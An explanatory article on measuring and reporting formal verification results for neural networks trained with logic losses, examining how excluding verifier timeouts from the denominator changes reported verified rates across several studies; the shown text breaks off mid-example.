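# How verification success is measured and reported for neural networks trained with logic losses

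## From a logic loss to a verified percentage

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that are set by training on examples. For an image classifier, the examples are pictures with their correct labels, and the training loss measures how far the network's outputs are from those labels. This procedure does not include rules that the network should obey on inputs nobody has collected, such as that a slight change of brightness must not change the label, or that a controller must never steer a car off the road. Formal verification tries to prove that the finished network obeys such rules, but it can prove little about networks trained this way. In *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021) tried to prove that the outputs of accurate image classifiers would remain stable under small changes to a picture.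 For the classifiers with ordinary training, they succeeded on at most 1.5% of the test images.

One response is to train the network with a logic loss. A researcher writes the rule as a logical formula, the specification, and a *differentiable logic* translates it into a real-valued function, the *logic loss*, which gradient descent can minimise along with the ordinary loss. After training, a program called a *verifier* tries to prove that the network meets the specification for every input in a region, or to find an input that breaks it. Casadio and colleagues call this process the continuous verification cycle, because if the proof fails, the engineer retrains the network to satisfy the property and tries again. Papers usually report a single percentage, the share of cases that the verifier proved, next to the same percentage for a *baseline*, the network trained without the logic loss.

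### From a rule to a penalty

Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, give the general form of a specification as ∀x. P(x) → Q(f(x)). For every input x in the region P, the network's output f(x) must meet the condition Q. The region sets a lower and an upper bound for each input coordinate. For a controller, these bounds can come from physical limits on speed or distance. For images, the region is usually a small cube around one image from the dataset, in which each pixel may change by at most a fixed amount, the *radius* ε. A 28 × 28 greyscale image has 784 pixels, so the cube has 784 dimensions.

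Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024) observe that people commonly write the same specification three times, for the training framework, the verifier and the theorem prover that reasons about the rest of the system, and then judge informally that the three versions agree. Their tool, Vehicle, is a specification language with a compiler that produces all three from one text. Their example is a neural network controller for a car in a cross-wind. If the last two sensor readings both put the car within 3.25 metres of the middle of the road, then the controller's output, plus twice the current reading, minus the previous one, must lie between −1.25 and 1.25. The network takes readings on a scale from 0 to 1, but the Vehicle file contains the conversion, so an engineer can check the bounds in metres.

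One of the first translations made for deep learning came from Fischer, Balunović and colleagues (2019), in *DL2*. The rules are short. A comparison a ≤ b becomes max(a − b, 0), the amount by which a overshoots b. "And" becomes addition and "or" becomes multiplication. Negation has no rule of its own: DL2 pushes it inwards until it turns one comparison into another, so that "not a ≤ b" becomes b < a. Flinkow and Monahan (2026), in *Machine Learning with Verifiable Guarantees*, use a constraint small enough to work by hand, namely that an output must lie between 5 and 10. The formula is 5 ≤ f(x) ∧ f(x) ≤ 10, and its loss is

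max(0, 5 − f(x)) + max(0, f(x) − 10).

The loss is 2 for an output of 3 or 12, and 0 for an output of 7. Below 5 the loss has slope −1, so gradient descent pushes the output up. Above 10 the slope is +1, so gradient descent pushes it down. Between the bounds the loss is flat. Fischer and colleagues prove that, in general, the DL2 loss is zero exactly when the formula is true. But a zero loss at one input doesn't show whether the formula holds at the neighbouring points in the cube, which the specification also covers.

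Other logics differ mainly in their scale. Fuzzy logics assign each formula a degree of truth between 0 and 1, and the loss is 1 minus that degree. *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* (Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues, 2026) introduced Quantitative Linear Logic (QLL). QLL uses all real numbers and counts values of zero or below as true, so a constraint that holds comfortably has a lower value than one that barely holds.

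### Searching for a violation and training on it

Training can only handle individual points, so it needs a bad point from each cube. The standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts somewhere in the cube around a training image, computes how the logic loss changes with each pixel, moves all the pixels a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls any pixel that has left the cube back to its boundary. After some tens of steps, the end point x\* serves as the candidate counterexample. Fischer and colleagues first considered adding "stay inside the cube" to the loss as a penalty term. But such a term can differ greatly in size from the rest of the loss, and gradient methods then greedily optimize one of the two, so they enforced the constraint by projection instead.

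The optimiser now changes the weights to lower a weighted sum,

total loss = λ₁ · prediction loss at (x, y) + λ₂ · logic loss at x\*,

where y is the correct label, and moves on to the next batch of images. The two weights need care, because a logic loss with tiny gradients has no effect and one with huge gradients ruins the predictions. Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2024), in *Comparing differentiable logics for learning with logical constraints*, had set them by grid search in an earlier study and came to regard that comparison as unfair to some logics. In the revised paper of March 2025 they let an adaptive method called GradNorm balance the terms during training.

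PGD can get stuck on the flat stretch of the DL2 loss. If the output at the starting point is 7, the slope is zero and PGD stays where it is, even if another point of the same cube has an output of 4. (Random restarts help, since a few of them may begin outside the flat stretch.) The original DL2 procedure avoids the problem for this constraint by minimising the loss of the *negated* constraint. "Below 5 or above 10" translates into a product which, between the bounds, equals (f(x) − 5) · (10 − f(x)). This is 6 at an output of 7 and shrinks as the output falls towards 5, so the search has a slope to follow. The later comparisons by Flinkow's groups maximise the loss of the constraint itself, so the flat stretch is a problem there. QLL removes it. Its "and" combines two values a and b into (1/p) · log(e^(pa) + e^(pb)), where p sets how closely the result follows the larger of the two. With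 p = 1 and an output of 7, the two values are −2 and −3 and the result is about −1.69. The result rises as the output drops towards 5, so a search that maximises it can move in that direction.

So a search can find nothing for reasons that have more to do with the loss function than with the network. The same kind of search is later used to measure networks, where it has the same weakness.

### What the verifier does

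After training, the weights stay fixed. Both Flinkow comparisons use the verifier Marabou, which *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes. Marabou represents the network's arithmetic as a system of constraints, adds the bounds of the input region and the opposite of the desired output condition, and then looks for values that satisfy all of them. In the small example, one such problem is to find an input in the region with an output below 5, and another is to find one with an output above 10. A solution to either is a counterexample. If neither problem has a solution, the output lies between 5 and 10 for every input in the region, including those that no search visited.

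The problem is hard because the network's units are not all linear. A common unit, the ReLU, passes on a positive input unchanged and turns a negative one into zero, so it has two linear pieces. Marabou first computes bounds on the value that each unit can take. If the bounds show that a unit always stays on one piece, the unit becomes an ordinary linear equation. For the remaining units, Marabou splits the problem into cases, one for each piece, and tightens the bounds again within each case. It continues until it has ruled out every case or found a counterexample. The number of cases can double with every undecided unit, and the general problem is NP-hard, so experimenters set a time limit and keep their networks small. When the result is "no solution", Marabou can also write a certificate that a separate checker goes through step by step.

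Marabou is one of many verifiers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compares such tools on common file formats and the same hardware. Research on logic losses often uses Marabou with Vehicle, which accepts richer formulas than a verifier can take directly. According to the manual page *Verifying a specification*, Vehicle generates queries from the specification, runs Marabou on them, and uses the results to determine whether the original property holds.

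A *query* is one such question about one network, one input region and one output condition. It is *verified* if the verifier proves that the condition holds for the whole region, and *falsified* if the verifier returns a counterexample. If the verifier does neither because it reaches the time limit, hits an error or returns "unknown", the query is *unresolved*.

### Samples, attacks and proofs

Casadio and colleagues distinguish three measures of how well a network meets a specification. Let X be a finite set of images, B(x) the cube around image x, and Q the output condition. Square brackets equal 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if false.

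Constraint accuracy = (1/|X|) · Σ over x in X of (1/n) · Σ over z in S(x) of [Q holds at z], where S(x) is a set of n random points from B(x).

Constraint security = (1/|X|) · Σ over x in X of [Q holds at A(x)], where A(x) is the point in B(x) that an attack such as PGD returns.

Constraint satisfaction = (1/|X|) · Σ over x in X of [Q holds at every z in B(x)].

The original definitions average over the training set, while the later experiments average over test images. The names can also mislead. Casadio and colleagues note that the DL2 paper calls the figure measured by attack "constraint accuracy", so an older table with that heading may show what is now called constraint security.

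Random sampling is the weakest of the three because violations can occupy a tiny part of a cube with hundreds of dimensions, and random points miss them. Casadio and colleagues measured constraint accuracies of 100% and above 98% for two of their robustness properties, but did not discuss them further because such high values are no use for comparison.

An attack does better, but its errors can only raise the measured success rate. The point A(x) lies inside B(x), so if the condition holds on all of B(x), it also holds at A(x). Every image that counts towards constraint satisfaction therefore counts towards constraint security too. If the attack misses a violation, it adds a false success. It can't add a false failure, because anyone can confirm a violation by running the network on the point the attack found. On the same images and at the same radius, then, constraint security is equal to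 or higher than the true rate. The size of the gap depends on the attack. Flinkow and colleagues point to badly chosen attack settings, such as a fixed step size, and use a variant called Auto-PGD that adapts the step size as it runs. The 2026 QLL paper measures constraint security with two attacks, one that tries to increase the loss of the logic used in training and one that always tries to increase the QLL loss. This reduces the risk that a network looks safe only because the loss it was trained with produces a weak attack.

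Constraint satisfaction is the quantity that everybody wants, and the formula for it assumes that someone knows the answer for each image. A verifier with a time limit does not deliver that. It delivers three counts: V verified queries, F falsified and U unresolved. There are at least three ways to turn them into a percentage:

strict verified rate = V / (V + F + U)

decided-only rate = V / (V + F)

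upper rate = (V + U) / (V + F + U)

The strict rate counts every unresolved query as a failure, and the upper rate counts every one as a success. If the verifier's proofs and counterexamples are correct, the true rate lies between the two. The difference between them is the unresolved share. For example, if 40 of 100 queries are verified, 20 are falsified and 40 are unresolved, the strict rate is 40%, the upper rate is 80%, and the decided-only rate is 67%.

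The decided-only rate always falls between the other two, or coincides with them when nothing is unresolved, but it is not a bound on the true rate. It equals the true rate only if the unresolved queries would have split between true and false in the same proportion as the decided ones. There is no reason to expect that, because a time limit removes the slow queries, not a random selection. If PGD has already found a violation for an image whose query ran out of time, that image is a known failure and no longer belongs in U, which lowers the top of the range a little.

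### The two main experiments

The verification experiment in the 2025 comparison is small and fully specified. Flinkow and colleagues trained three versions of one classifier for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits: a baseline, one with DL2 and one with a fuzzy logic. The classifier is deliberately very small, with two convolutional layers of 4 and 8 filters followed by layers of 16 and 10 units. The specification requires the score of the correct digit to stay at or above 3.0 everywhere in a cube of radius 0.4. These scores are the network's raw outputs (logits). Probabilities would be easier to interpret, but they need the softmax function, which Marabou could not handle in this setting. The researchers dropped an earlier candidate specification, that the output should change little when the picture changes little, because it compares two runs of the network at once, which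 the tools could not verify either.

They then drew 500 of the 10,000 MNIST test images at random and ran Marabou through Vehicle at the training radius and four smaller ones (0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.35), with a limit of 30 seconds per image. The 7,500 queries, covering three networks, five radii and 500 images, took just under 19 hours on a desktop processor. The published percentages are decided-only rates, with the raw counts beside them.

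In May 2026, Flinkow and colleagues ran a wider comparison of QLL with DL2, four fuzzy logics, a logic that began as a measure for Signal Temporal Logic (STL), and a baseline that used neither a logic loss nor adversarial training. They used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothes and shoes in the same format), and their own dataset of 340 colour photographs of dice, 68 of them for testing. Some of the specifications are robustness conditions on the score of the correct class. Another requires a garment's correct class to outscore every footwear class, and a shoe's correct class to outscore every garment class. For the dice, when three faces are visible, the network must predict exactly one face from each opposite pair, because two opposite faces can't be visible at once.

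The paper reports means and standard deviations over five random seeds for every configuration, whereas the 2025 verification table gives a single figure for each network and radius. The verifier was again Marabou through Vehicle, with the same 30-second limit, at the training radius and at half of it. It was run on a fixed random subset of each test set, but the paper does not state the size of the subset. Verification took almost nine days of computing, more than twice as long as training. The results table lists the verified and unknown shares of all queries in separate columns. The verified share is therefore the strict verified rate, and adding the unknown share gives the upper rate.

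## Timeouts and unknown results in the denominator

In their 2025 comparison, Flinkow and colleagues report that the network trained with DL2 reached a verified constraint satisfaction of 20.51% at radius 0.4. This is 73 of 356 queries, because, as they explain in a footnote, the table excludes queries that timed out. They ran Marabou on 500 images, and 144 queries reached the 30-second limit. Measured against all 500 images, the 73 proofs give a rate of 14.6%. If the constraint also held for all 144 unresolved queries, the rate would be 43.4%.

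The paper reports such a fraction for every network and radius with any timeouts. The decided-only rate below comes from the paper. The other two rates, and the counts of falsified and unresolved queries, are calculated from the reported fractions and the total of 500.

| Radius | Network | Verified | Falsified | Unresolved | Strict rate | Decided-only rate | Upper rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
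| 0.1 | Baseline | 195 | 196 | 109 | 39.0% | 49.9% | 60.8% |
| 0.1 | DL2 | 495 | 1 | 4 | 99.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| 0.1 | Fuzzy logic | 498 | 1 | 1 | 99.6% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| 0.2 | Baseline | 3 | 441 | 56 | 0.6% | 0.7% | 11.8% |
| 0.2 | DL2 | 384 | 29 | 87 | 76.8% | 93.0% | 94.2% |
| 0.2 | Fuzzy logic | 368 | 29 | 103 | 73.6% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| 0.3 | Baseline | 0 | 500 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.3 | DL2 | 183 | 148 | 169 | 36.6% | 55.3% | 70.4% |
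| 0.3 | Fuzzy logic | 157 | 144 | 199 | 31.4% | 52.2% | 71.2% |
| 0.35 | Baseline | 0 | 500 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.35 | DL2 | 117 | 228 | 155 | 23.4% | 33.9% | 54.4% |
| 0.35 | Fuzzy logic | 84 | 225 | 191 | 16.8% | 27.2% | 55.0% |
| 0.4 | Baseline | 0 | 500 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.4 | DL2 | 73 | 283 | 144 | 14.6% | 20.5% | 43.4% |
| 0.4 | Fuzzy logic | 27 | 266 | 207 | 5.4% | 9.2% | 46.8% |

Flinkow and colleagues draw two main conclusions, and the results support both. The first is that training with either logic greatly improves verified satisfaction over the baseline. DL2's worst case is better than the baseline's best case, at 99.0% against 60.8% for radius 0.1 and 76.8% against 11.8% for radius 0.2. At radius 0.3 and above, Marabou refuted the baseline on all 500 images, so a logic-trained network is ahead if even one image is verified. The second conclusion is that verified satisfaction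 at radius 0.4 is far below the 100% constraint security estimated with the attack. Marabou found counterexamples for 283 of the DL2 network's 500 images, so the network violates the specification on at least 56.6% of them, however the timeouts would have ended.

DL2 probably has a higher true rate than fuzzy logic at radius 0.4, but the counts don't settle it. DL2's decided-only rate is more than twice fuzzy logic's, but its true rate can lie anywhere from 14.6% to 43.4%, and fuzzy logic's anywhere from 5.4% to 46.8%. The DL2 network has more proofs (73 against 27) and also more refutations (283 against 266), so the order depends on the undecided queries, 144 for DL2 and 207 for fuzzy logic. If the same share of these were true for both networks, DL2 would stay ahead until that share reached 73%. If none of DL2's were true, fuzzy logic would need only 47 of its 207 to overtake it. The ranges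 overlap at the four smaller radii as well.

Dropping timeouts also changes the apparent size of the benefit over the baseline, and it can do so in either direction. If u is the unresolved share, then

decided-only rate = strict verified rate / (1 − u),

so each network's rate gets a boost that depends on its own timeouts. At radius 0.2, DL2 has 17.4% of its queries unresolved, and dropping them lifts its rate from 76.8% to 93.0%. The baseline has 11.2% unresolved, but with three proofs it has almost nothing to lift. DL2's gain over the baseline is therefore 76 percentage points by the strict rate and 92 by the decided-only rate. At radius 0.1 most of the timeouts are the baseline's, 109 against DL2's 4. Dropping them lifts the baseline from 39.0% to 49.9% and leaves DL2 almost where it was, so the gain shrinks from 60 points to 50. The convention did not consistently flatter the method under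 test.

The 92-point gain correctly estimates the difference in how often the specification holds only if, for each network, the unresolved queries split between true and false as the decided ones did. At radius 0.2, about 81 of DL2's 87 unresolved queries would have to be true, and none of the baseline's 56 (0.68% of 56 is less than half an image). But Marabou found neither a proof nor a counterexample for any of these queries in 30 seconds, and it is hard to see why nearly all of them should be true for one network and nearly all false for the other.

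### Which queries run out of time

As the radius grows, the baseline's unresolved count falls from 109 to 56 to zero. DL2's rises from 4 to 87 to 169, then falls slowly to 144. Timeouts are rare when a network clearly satisfies or clearly violates the specification.

The way Marabou works explains both ends. One counterexample is enough to finish a query, and a weak network has plenty, so Marabou quickly refutes the condition. If the network's output stays far above the threshold throughout the cube, rough bounds are enough for a proof. Queries are slow when the condition holds by a thin margin or fails only in a small corner of the cube. Rough bounds are then not enough and counterexamples are hard to find, so Marabou has to work through the cases. For a partly robust network, many images lead to queries of this kind.

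*Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification* (2026) has more direct evidence. For each pair of an image and a network, the researchers looked for the radius at which the property stops holding. They tried 20 radii between 0.001 and 0.4, then approached the change from both sides in steps of 0.002 until a query timed out. Even with an hour per query, they saw a substantial number of timeouts, particularly where the answer changes from "no counterexample exists" to "a counterexample exists". Their search deliberately ran extra queries near that change, which raises the number of timeouts there. The counts therefore don't show how common timeouts are in general, but they fit the pattern in the 2025 table.

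Timeouts also correlate with measurable features of the query. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) gives each query a "difficulty profile". One component is the share of unstable neurons, which are those the verifier's bounds cannot restrict to a single linear piece. The researchers measured how well each component separates timed-out queries from solved ones, and found that timeouts can depend on combinations of components. Dropping timeouts therefore removes a particular kind of query from the sample.

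Training changes how many such queries a network has. *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (2020) studied networks whose weights and activations take only two values. Verifying a given network was slower at larger radii, but at a fixed radius it was faster for networks trained against larger perturbations, perhaps because a network that is less sensitive to its input lets the solver learn simpler rules about how its neurons are related. The 2025 table shows a similar pattern at radius 0.1, where logic training almost eliminates the timeouts. At larger radii, logic training increases them, because the baseline fails so badly that Marabou refutes it at once, while queries on the logic-trained networks are still hard to decide. A logic loss therefore changes both the number of true queries and the number of undecided ones, and the decided-only rate mixes the two effects.

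Some queries go unresolved well before the time limit. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports an experiment in which verifiers had 900 seconds for each problem in the NeuroCodeBench 2.0 benchmark. More than half of the inconclusive verdicts came close to the limit. Almost a third came in the first seconds, which the researchers take as a sign that many verifiers reject a large number of the problems. A longer limit would not help with a rejected problem, so it is useful to count rejections and timeouts separately. Flinkow and colleagues describe the unresolved queries in both of their comparisons as timeouts.

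### The case for dropping them

There is a reasonable argument for leaving unresolved queries out of the denominator. A timeout neither proves nor refutes the specification. The strict rate counts it as a failure of the network, but the verifier may be too weak or the time limit too short. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* provides an extreme example, a benchmark in which every query comes with an analytic proof that the network is robust. The strict rate would count every timeout on this benchmark as a failure, even though the specification is true.

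*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), a paper on finding circuits inside a network with provable guarantees, drops timeouts "for fairness". This does little harm there, because the timeouts are few and the paper reports how many there are. In the main results they make up 1% of cases on MNIST and CIFAR-10, 1.6% on a set of traffic signs and 5% on an aircraft-taxiing task, though the taxiing average reaches 8.6% in one set of variations. When 1% of queries are unresolved, the strict and upper rates differ by one percentage point, so it hardly matters which one a paper reports. The paper also uses a single filter, reporting robustness only for the batches on which the sampling-based method's check reached an answer.

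In the 2025 comparison, the unresolved share reaches 41.4%, and each network's percentage excludes the images that Marabou could not decide for that network. At radius 0.4, DL2's percentage covers 356 images and fuzzy logic's covers 293. Even if both networks faced the same 500 images, the two groups may have as few as 149 in common. Restricting the comparison to images that Marabou decided for both networks would judge them on the same set, although it would still leave out the hard images. This would require the results for each image, which can't be recovered from the totals.

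A network can also get a higher decided-only rate because it is hard to analyse. With one proof, no refutations and 499 timeouts, it would score 100%.

Whether the strict rate is unfair to the network depends on what the rate is supposed to measure. Someone who needs a guarantee wants to know how many images can be verified within a given budget, and the strict rate gives that number. It does not imply that the remaining images are unsafe. The verification competition's rules include a similar idea. *VNN-COMP 2025 Report* (Kaulen et al., 2025) defines an instance as a property, a network and a timeout, so running out of time is an outcome of the instance, just as a proof is.

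Anyone who wants to know how often the specification holds needs a range, and papers reported one well before the 2025 comparison. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018) allowed 120 seconds per image and reported the proved share as a lower bound on the true accuracy under attack. It also reported two upper bounds, one from the verifier's own counterexamples and one from a 40-step PGD attack. The gap between the lower bound and the verifier's upper bound is the share of images that timed out. The paper also counted each timed-out query as 120 seconds in the average solving time, so that leaving out hard queries could not make a network look fast.

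*Knowing When to Stop* (2019) presents the same information in a chart. Its network reads an image and writes out a sequence, and the attacker tries to make the sequence longer than the correct one. For each radius, coloured bands show the shares of images that are provably robust, vulnerable or unknown. At small radii, the verifier can prove that no attack will succeed. As the radius grows, the verifier starts to time out, and a large share of the images becomes unknown.

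### How the group changed its reporting

Flinkow's group has since moved from the decided-only rate to the strict one. The change is easiest to follow in the group's posters and slides, which have little room for footnotes. On a poster about the 2025 comparison, Flinkow and colleagues repeated the results for radii 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. They kept the fractions and the 30-second limit but dropped the sentence explaining that the percentages exclude timeouts, so readers can only tell by noticing that 413 is less than 500.

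In the dice experiments, the specification forbids the network from predicting two opposite faces of a die at the same time. Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan compare existing logics with a new, smooth one of their own at radius 16/255 in their 2025 poster *Property-driven Machine Learning with Differentiable Logics*. They report a verified satisfaction of 100% (66/66) for the new logic and 0% (0/49) for DL2. The test set has 69 images, and the poster does not mention timeouts. If the missing images are timeouts, as in the earlier paper, the strict rate of the new logic is 95.7%, and the true rate for DL2 is at most 29.0%. The new logic does much better than DL2 by any of these measures, but "100%" looks like a result for the whole test set, and three of the 69 images have no proof.

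In October 2025, the fractions still included only decided cases. *A Framework for Property-driven Machine Learning in PyTorch* (Flinkow, 2025) reports 15.9% (10/63) for the baseline, 43.1% (22/51) for DL2 and 100% (68/68) for the new logic, at the smaller radius of 4/255. This time the new logic's 100% covers 68 images. With 68 as the denominator for all three, the baseline has 14.7% and DL2 has 32.4%, so DL2's gain over the baseline is 18 percentage points instead of 27.

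In the January 2026 slides *Differentiable Logic for Correct-by-Construction Neural Networks*, Flinkow (2026) puts the number of timed-out images in a superscript next to each percentage, such as 1.8% with 11 timeouts for STL at radius 16/255. The slides give no denominators, and the percentages don't seem to treat timeouts consistently. Assuming 68 test images again, STL's 1.8% fits one proof among the 57 decided images, whereas DL2's 83.8% at radius 4/255 fits 57 proofs among all 68. The timeout counts are of limited use if readers can't tell whether the percentages already include them.

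By March, readers could work out from the reported figures how timeouts were counted. Flinkow and Monahan report 91.2% for the new logic at radius 16/255, with five timeouts. That is 62 of 68, so the timeouts are in the denominator. The old convention would have given 62 of 63, or 98.4%, so the new one lowers the reported result for the group's own method by about seven points.

### Which results of May 2026 survive the timeouts

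The QLL paper of May 2026 reports verified and unknown queries in separate columns, so readers can test whether the timeouts could change which logic ranks first. The test counts all unknown queries as failures for the logic with the highest verified share and as successes for every other logic. If the leader is still ahead, no outcome of the timeouts could put another logic ahead of it. The test also works on the averages over five random seeds that Flinkow and colleagues report, because a bound that holds for each run also holds for the average.

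The table below applies it at the training radius. Where the paper tried more than one value of the parameter p for QLL, the table uses the one with the highest verified share.

| Specification and images | Strict rate of QLL | Highest upper rate of a rival | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing kept apart from footwear, Fashion-MNIST | 97.4% | 67.6% (DL2) | +29.8 |
| Correct class scores highest, Fashion-MNIST | 23.2% | 12.0% (DL2) | +11.2 |
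| Correct class scores highest, MNIST | 46.0% | 36.8% (DL2) | +9.2 |
| No two opposite faces, dice | 82.9% | 82.7% (STL) | +0.2 |
| Exactly one of each opposite pair, dice | 14.7% | 15.0% (STL) | −0.3 |
| Correct class above a threshold, Fashion-MNIST | 99.0% | 100% (STL) | −1.0 |
| Correct class above a threshold, MNIST | 93.4% | 100% (STL) | −6.6 |

In the first three rows, QLL is ahead however the timed-out queries would have resolved. For clothing and footwear, this is true of all four settings of p, the weakest of which has a strict rate of 87.2%. STL and QLL tie in the last two rows, where their verified and unknown shares are identical. Both are far ahead of DL2, whose upper rates are 33.0% on Fashion-MNIST and 53.4% on MNIST.

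The dice results are much closer. QLL's lead over STL on the "exactly one" rule disappears if all of STL's timeouts count as successes and all of QLL's as failures, though at half the radius it passes the test, with 42.4% against at most 36.5%. On the rule against opposite faces QLL passes by a fifth of a point, and that depends on the setting. With the parameter at 5 in both logics, as in the paper's main results table, STL has a strict rate of 73.5% and QLL an upper rate of 72.1%, so STL passes the test instead. (The differences between seeds are much larger than any of these margins.)

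QLL passes against the baseline in all seven experiments, but DL2 does not. On the rule against opposite faces, the true rate is between 13.5% and 17.9% for DL2 and between 12.4% and 18.0% for the baseline. On the "exactly one" rule, it is between 3.2% and 9.7% for DL2 and between 6.2% and 11.8% for the baseline. Because the ranges overlap, we can't tell from the counts whether training with DL2 helped or did harm on these two specifications.

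The old convention of dropping unresolved queries would have made some of these results look quite different. On clothing and footwear, DL2 verifies 31.0% of queries and the baseline 19.0%, a gap of 12 percentage points. But 36.6% of DL2's queries are unresolved, compared with 1.8% of the baseline's. Dropping them would widen the gap to about 30 points, calculated from the average shares. In the two threshold experiments, STL and QLL would both have scored 100%, because Marabou refuted no queries.

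Timeouts also complicate a broader claim in the paper. Flinkow and colleagues conclude that the gap between constraint security and the verified rate is consistently smaller after training with QLL, which would make the quick attack a better guide to the result of the slower proof. Timeouts widen this gap, as do violations that the attack misses. When the correct MNIST class has to score highest, the gap is about 22 points for QLL, and 30.0% of its queries are unresolved, so timeouts alone could explain the whole gap. For DL2 the gap is 60 points with 26.4% unresolved, which leaves about 34 points that timeouts can't explain. This comparison supports the claim, but the "exactly one" rule for dice does not, since the gap there is 37 points for QLL and 31 for STL. Resolving the timeouts could reverse this order, but only if the property held for nearly all of QLL's unresolved queries and failed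 for nearly all of STL's.

### Lowering the upper rate with an attack

The upper rate counts every unresolved query as true, but an attack can show that some are false. If the attack and the verifier work on the same images at the same radius, each gives an upper bound on the true rate, and the lower bound applies. Results for each image may reduce it further, because the attack and the verifier may have found violations on different images. Suppose the verifier finds violations on 40 of 100 images and the attack finds them on 30. The upper bound is 60% if all 30 are among the 40, and 30% if none are.

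An attack can lower the upper rate only if it finds violations that the verifier missed. The attack in the 2025 comparison found none in the two logic-trained networks, and it gave the baseline a constraint security of 79.68% at radius 0.4, where Marabou refuted all 500 images. The second attack in the QLL paper, which always uses the QLL loss, is stronger. On MNIST, when the correct class has to score highest, DL2's upper rate is 36.8%. An attack using DL2's own loss leaves 70.4% of the images without a known violation, so it doesn't lower that rate. The attack using the QLL loss leaves only 23.1%. If 23.1% is a valid upper bound, QLL's smallest possible lead over DL2 grows from 9 percentage points to 23.

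The attack also lowers DL2's upper rate for clothing and footwear, from 67.6% to 61.8%. It doesn't help on the "exactly one" rule for dice, where the timeouts could still put STL ahead of QLL, because it leaves 44.7% of the images unbroken and STL's upper rate is already 15.0%. Attacks may be more informative for networks with stronger training. In *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, the gap between accuracy under PGD attack and verified accuracy narrowed as the perturbations used in training grew.

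For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, Flinkow and colleagues ran the attacks on the whole test set of 10,000 images but ran Marabou only on a subset. Some images that the attack broke may be outside the subset, so the attack score only estimates the upper limit on the verified share for the subset. For the baseline, DL2, STL and QLL, the verified and unknown shares on these two datasets are multiples of 0.2%, which suggests five runs on 100 images each. If so, the standard error of a percentage is up to five points, and averaging over seeds doesn't remove it, because every seed uses the same images. The choice of images could account for the drop from 67.6% to 61.8%, but the drop from 36.8% to 23.1% is too large for that.

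The attack and the verifier also have to use the same radius. In the October 2025 slides, Flinkow reports a constraint security of 27.9% for DL2 on the dice, which is 19 of 68 images. In the same row, Marabou proved the specification for 22 images at radius 4/255, so the attack broke at least three images that Marabou proved. An attack can't break an image that has a proof at the same radius, so the attack presumably ran at the larger radius used in training. The 27.9% is therefore not an upper bound on the share of images that can be verified at 4/255.

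## How the time limit affects the count

Both main experiments gave Marabou 30 seconds per query. With a limit of 10 seconds or 10 minutes, the same networks would probably have had different verified rates. How much they differed would depend on how long individual queries take, which varies widely because the verifier has to split hard problems into cases.

### Why some queries take so much longer

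Take a tiny network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and the output

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

The specification requires y to stay at or below 2.5. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ can lie anywhere between −2 and 2, so each ReLU has an output between 0 and 2, and the simplest upper bound on y is 4. A better method encloses each ReLU between straight lines and lowers the bound to 3. That is still above 2.5, so the verifier has to split:

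- If x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, the first ReLU is zero and y is at most 2. This case is finished.
- If x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, the first ReLU passes on its input, but the straight-line bound on y is still 3. The verifier splits on the second ReLU. If x₁ ≥ x₂, then y = 2x₁, which is at most 2. If x₁ ≤ x₂, then y = x₁ + x₂, which is also at most 2.

The proof takes three cases. With a threshold of 5, the first bound would be enough and no case split would be needed. With a threshold of 1.5, the input (1, 0) is an immediate counterexample because its output is 2. The input region also affects the number of cases. If x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ between −0.1 and 0.1, both ReLU inputs are always positive, so the network reduces to y = 2x₁ and no split is needed.

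If k units are undecided, the verifier may have to check up to 2ᵏ cases. At a thousand cases per second, that would take at most 33 seconds for 15 undecided units, 17 minutes for 20 and nine hours for 25. In this worst case, raising the time limit from 30 seconds to 10 minutes allows only about four more undecided units, and raising it to an hour allows about seven more.

Verifiers usually do much better than the worst case, because settling one unit often settles others. According to Wu and colleagues, Marabou chooses the next split by estimating which unit matters most. Its search for a counterexample within each case is partly random. Two queries with the same number of undecided units can therefore take very different amounts of time, and a query that finishes just inside the limit might time out on a second run.

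### One network, many verified rates

Wu and colleagues list the solving times of individual queries, each of which had one processor core and up to an hour of CPU time. The first queries in the list ask whether a robot's controller can get caught in an endless loop. Marabou 2.0 settled all of the first 100, with 46 proofs and 54 counterexamples. The times show how many it would have settled under a shorter limit:

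| Time limit | Verified | Falsified | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 10 | 52 | 38 |
| 1 minute | 23 | 53 | 24 |
| 5 minutes | 41 | 54 | 5 |
| 10 minutes | 45 | 54 | 1 |
| 1 hour | 46 | 54 | 0 |

The strict verified rate rises from 10% to 46% as the time limit increases, with no change to the controllers. At 30 seconds the decided-only rate is 16%, also far too low, while the upper rate is 48%, which is nearly right. A short limit removes mostly proofs here, because most of the proofs took more than 30 seconds and most of the counterexamples took less than one. Image classifiers have many more inputs than these controllers and may behave differently.

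A solved-against-time plot has the time limit on the horizontal axis and the number of queries solved within it on the vertical axis. Anyone who has logged the solving times can draw the curve up to the limit used, without running the verifier again. When comparing training methods, it helps to draw separate curves for proofs and counterexamples. The published verified rate then corresponds to a single point on the proof curve.

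The proof curves of two networks can cross. In this invented example, the verifier checks networks A and B on the same 100 images:

| Time limit | Network | Verified | Falsified | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | A | 55 | 38 | 7 |
| 30 seconds | B | 40 | 15 | 45 |
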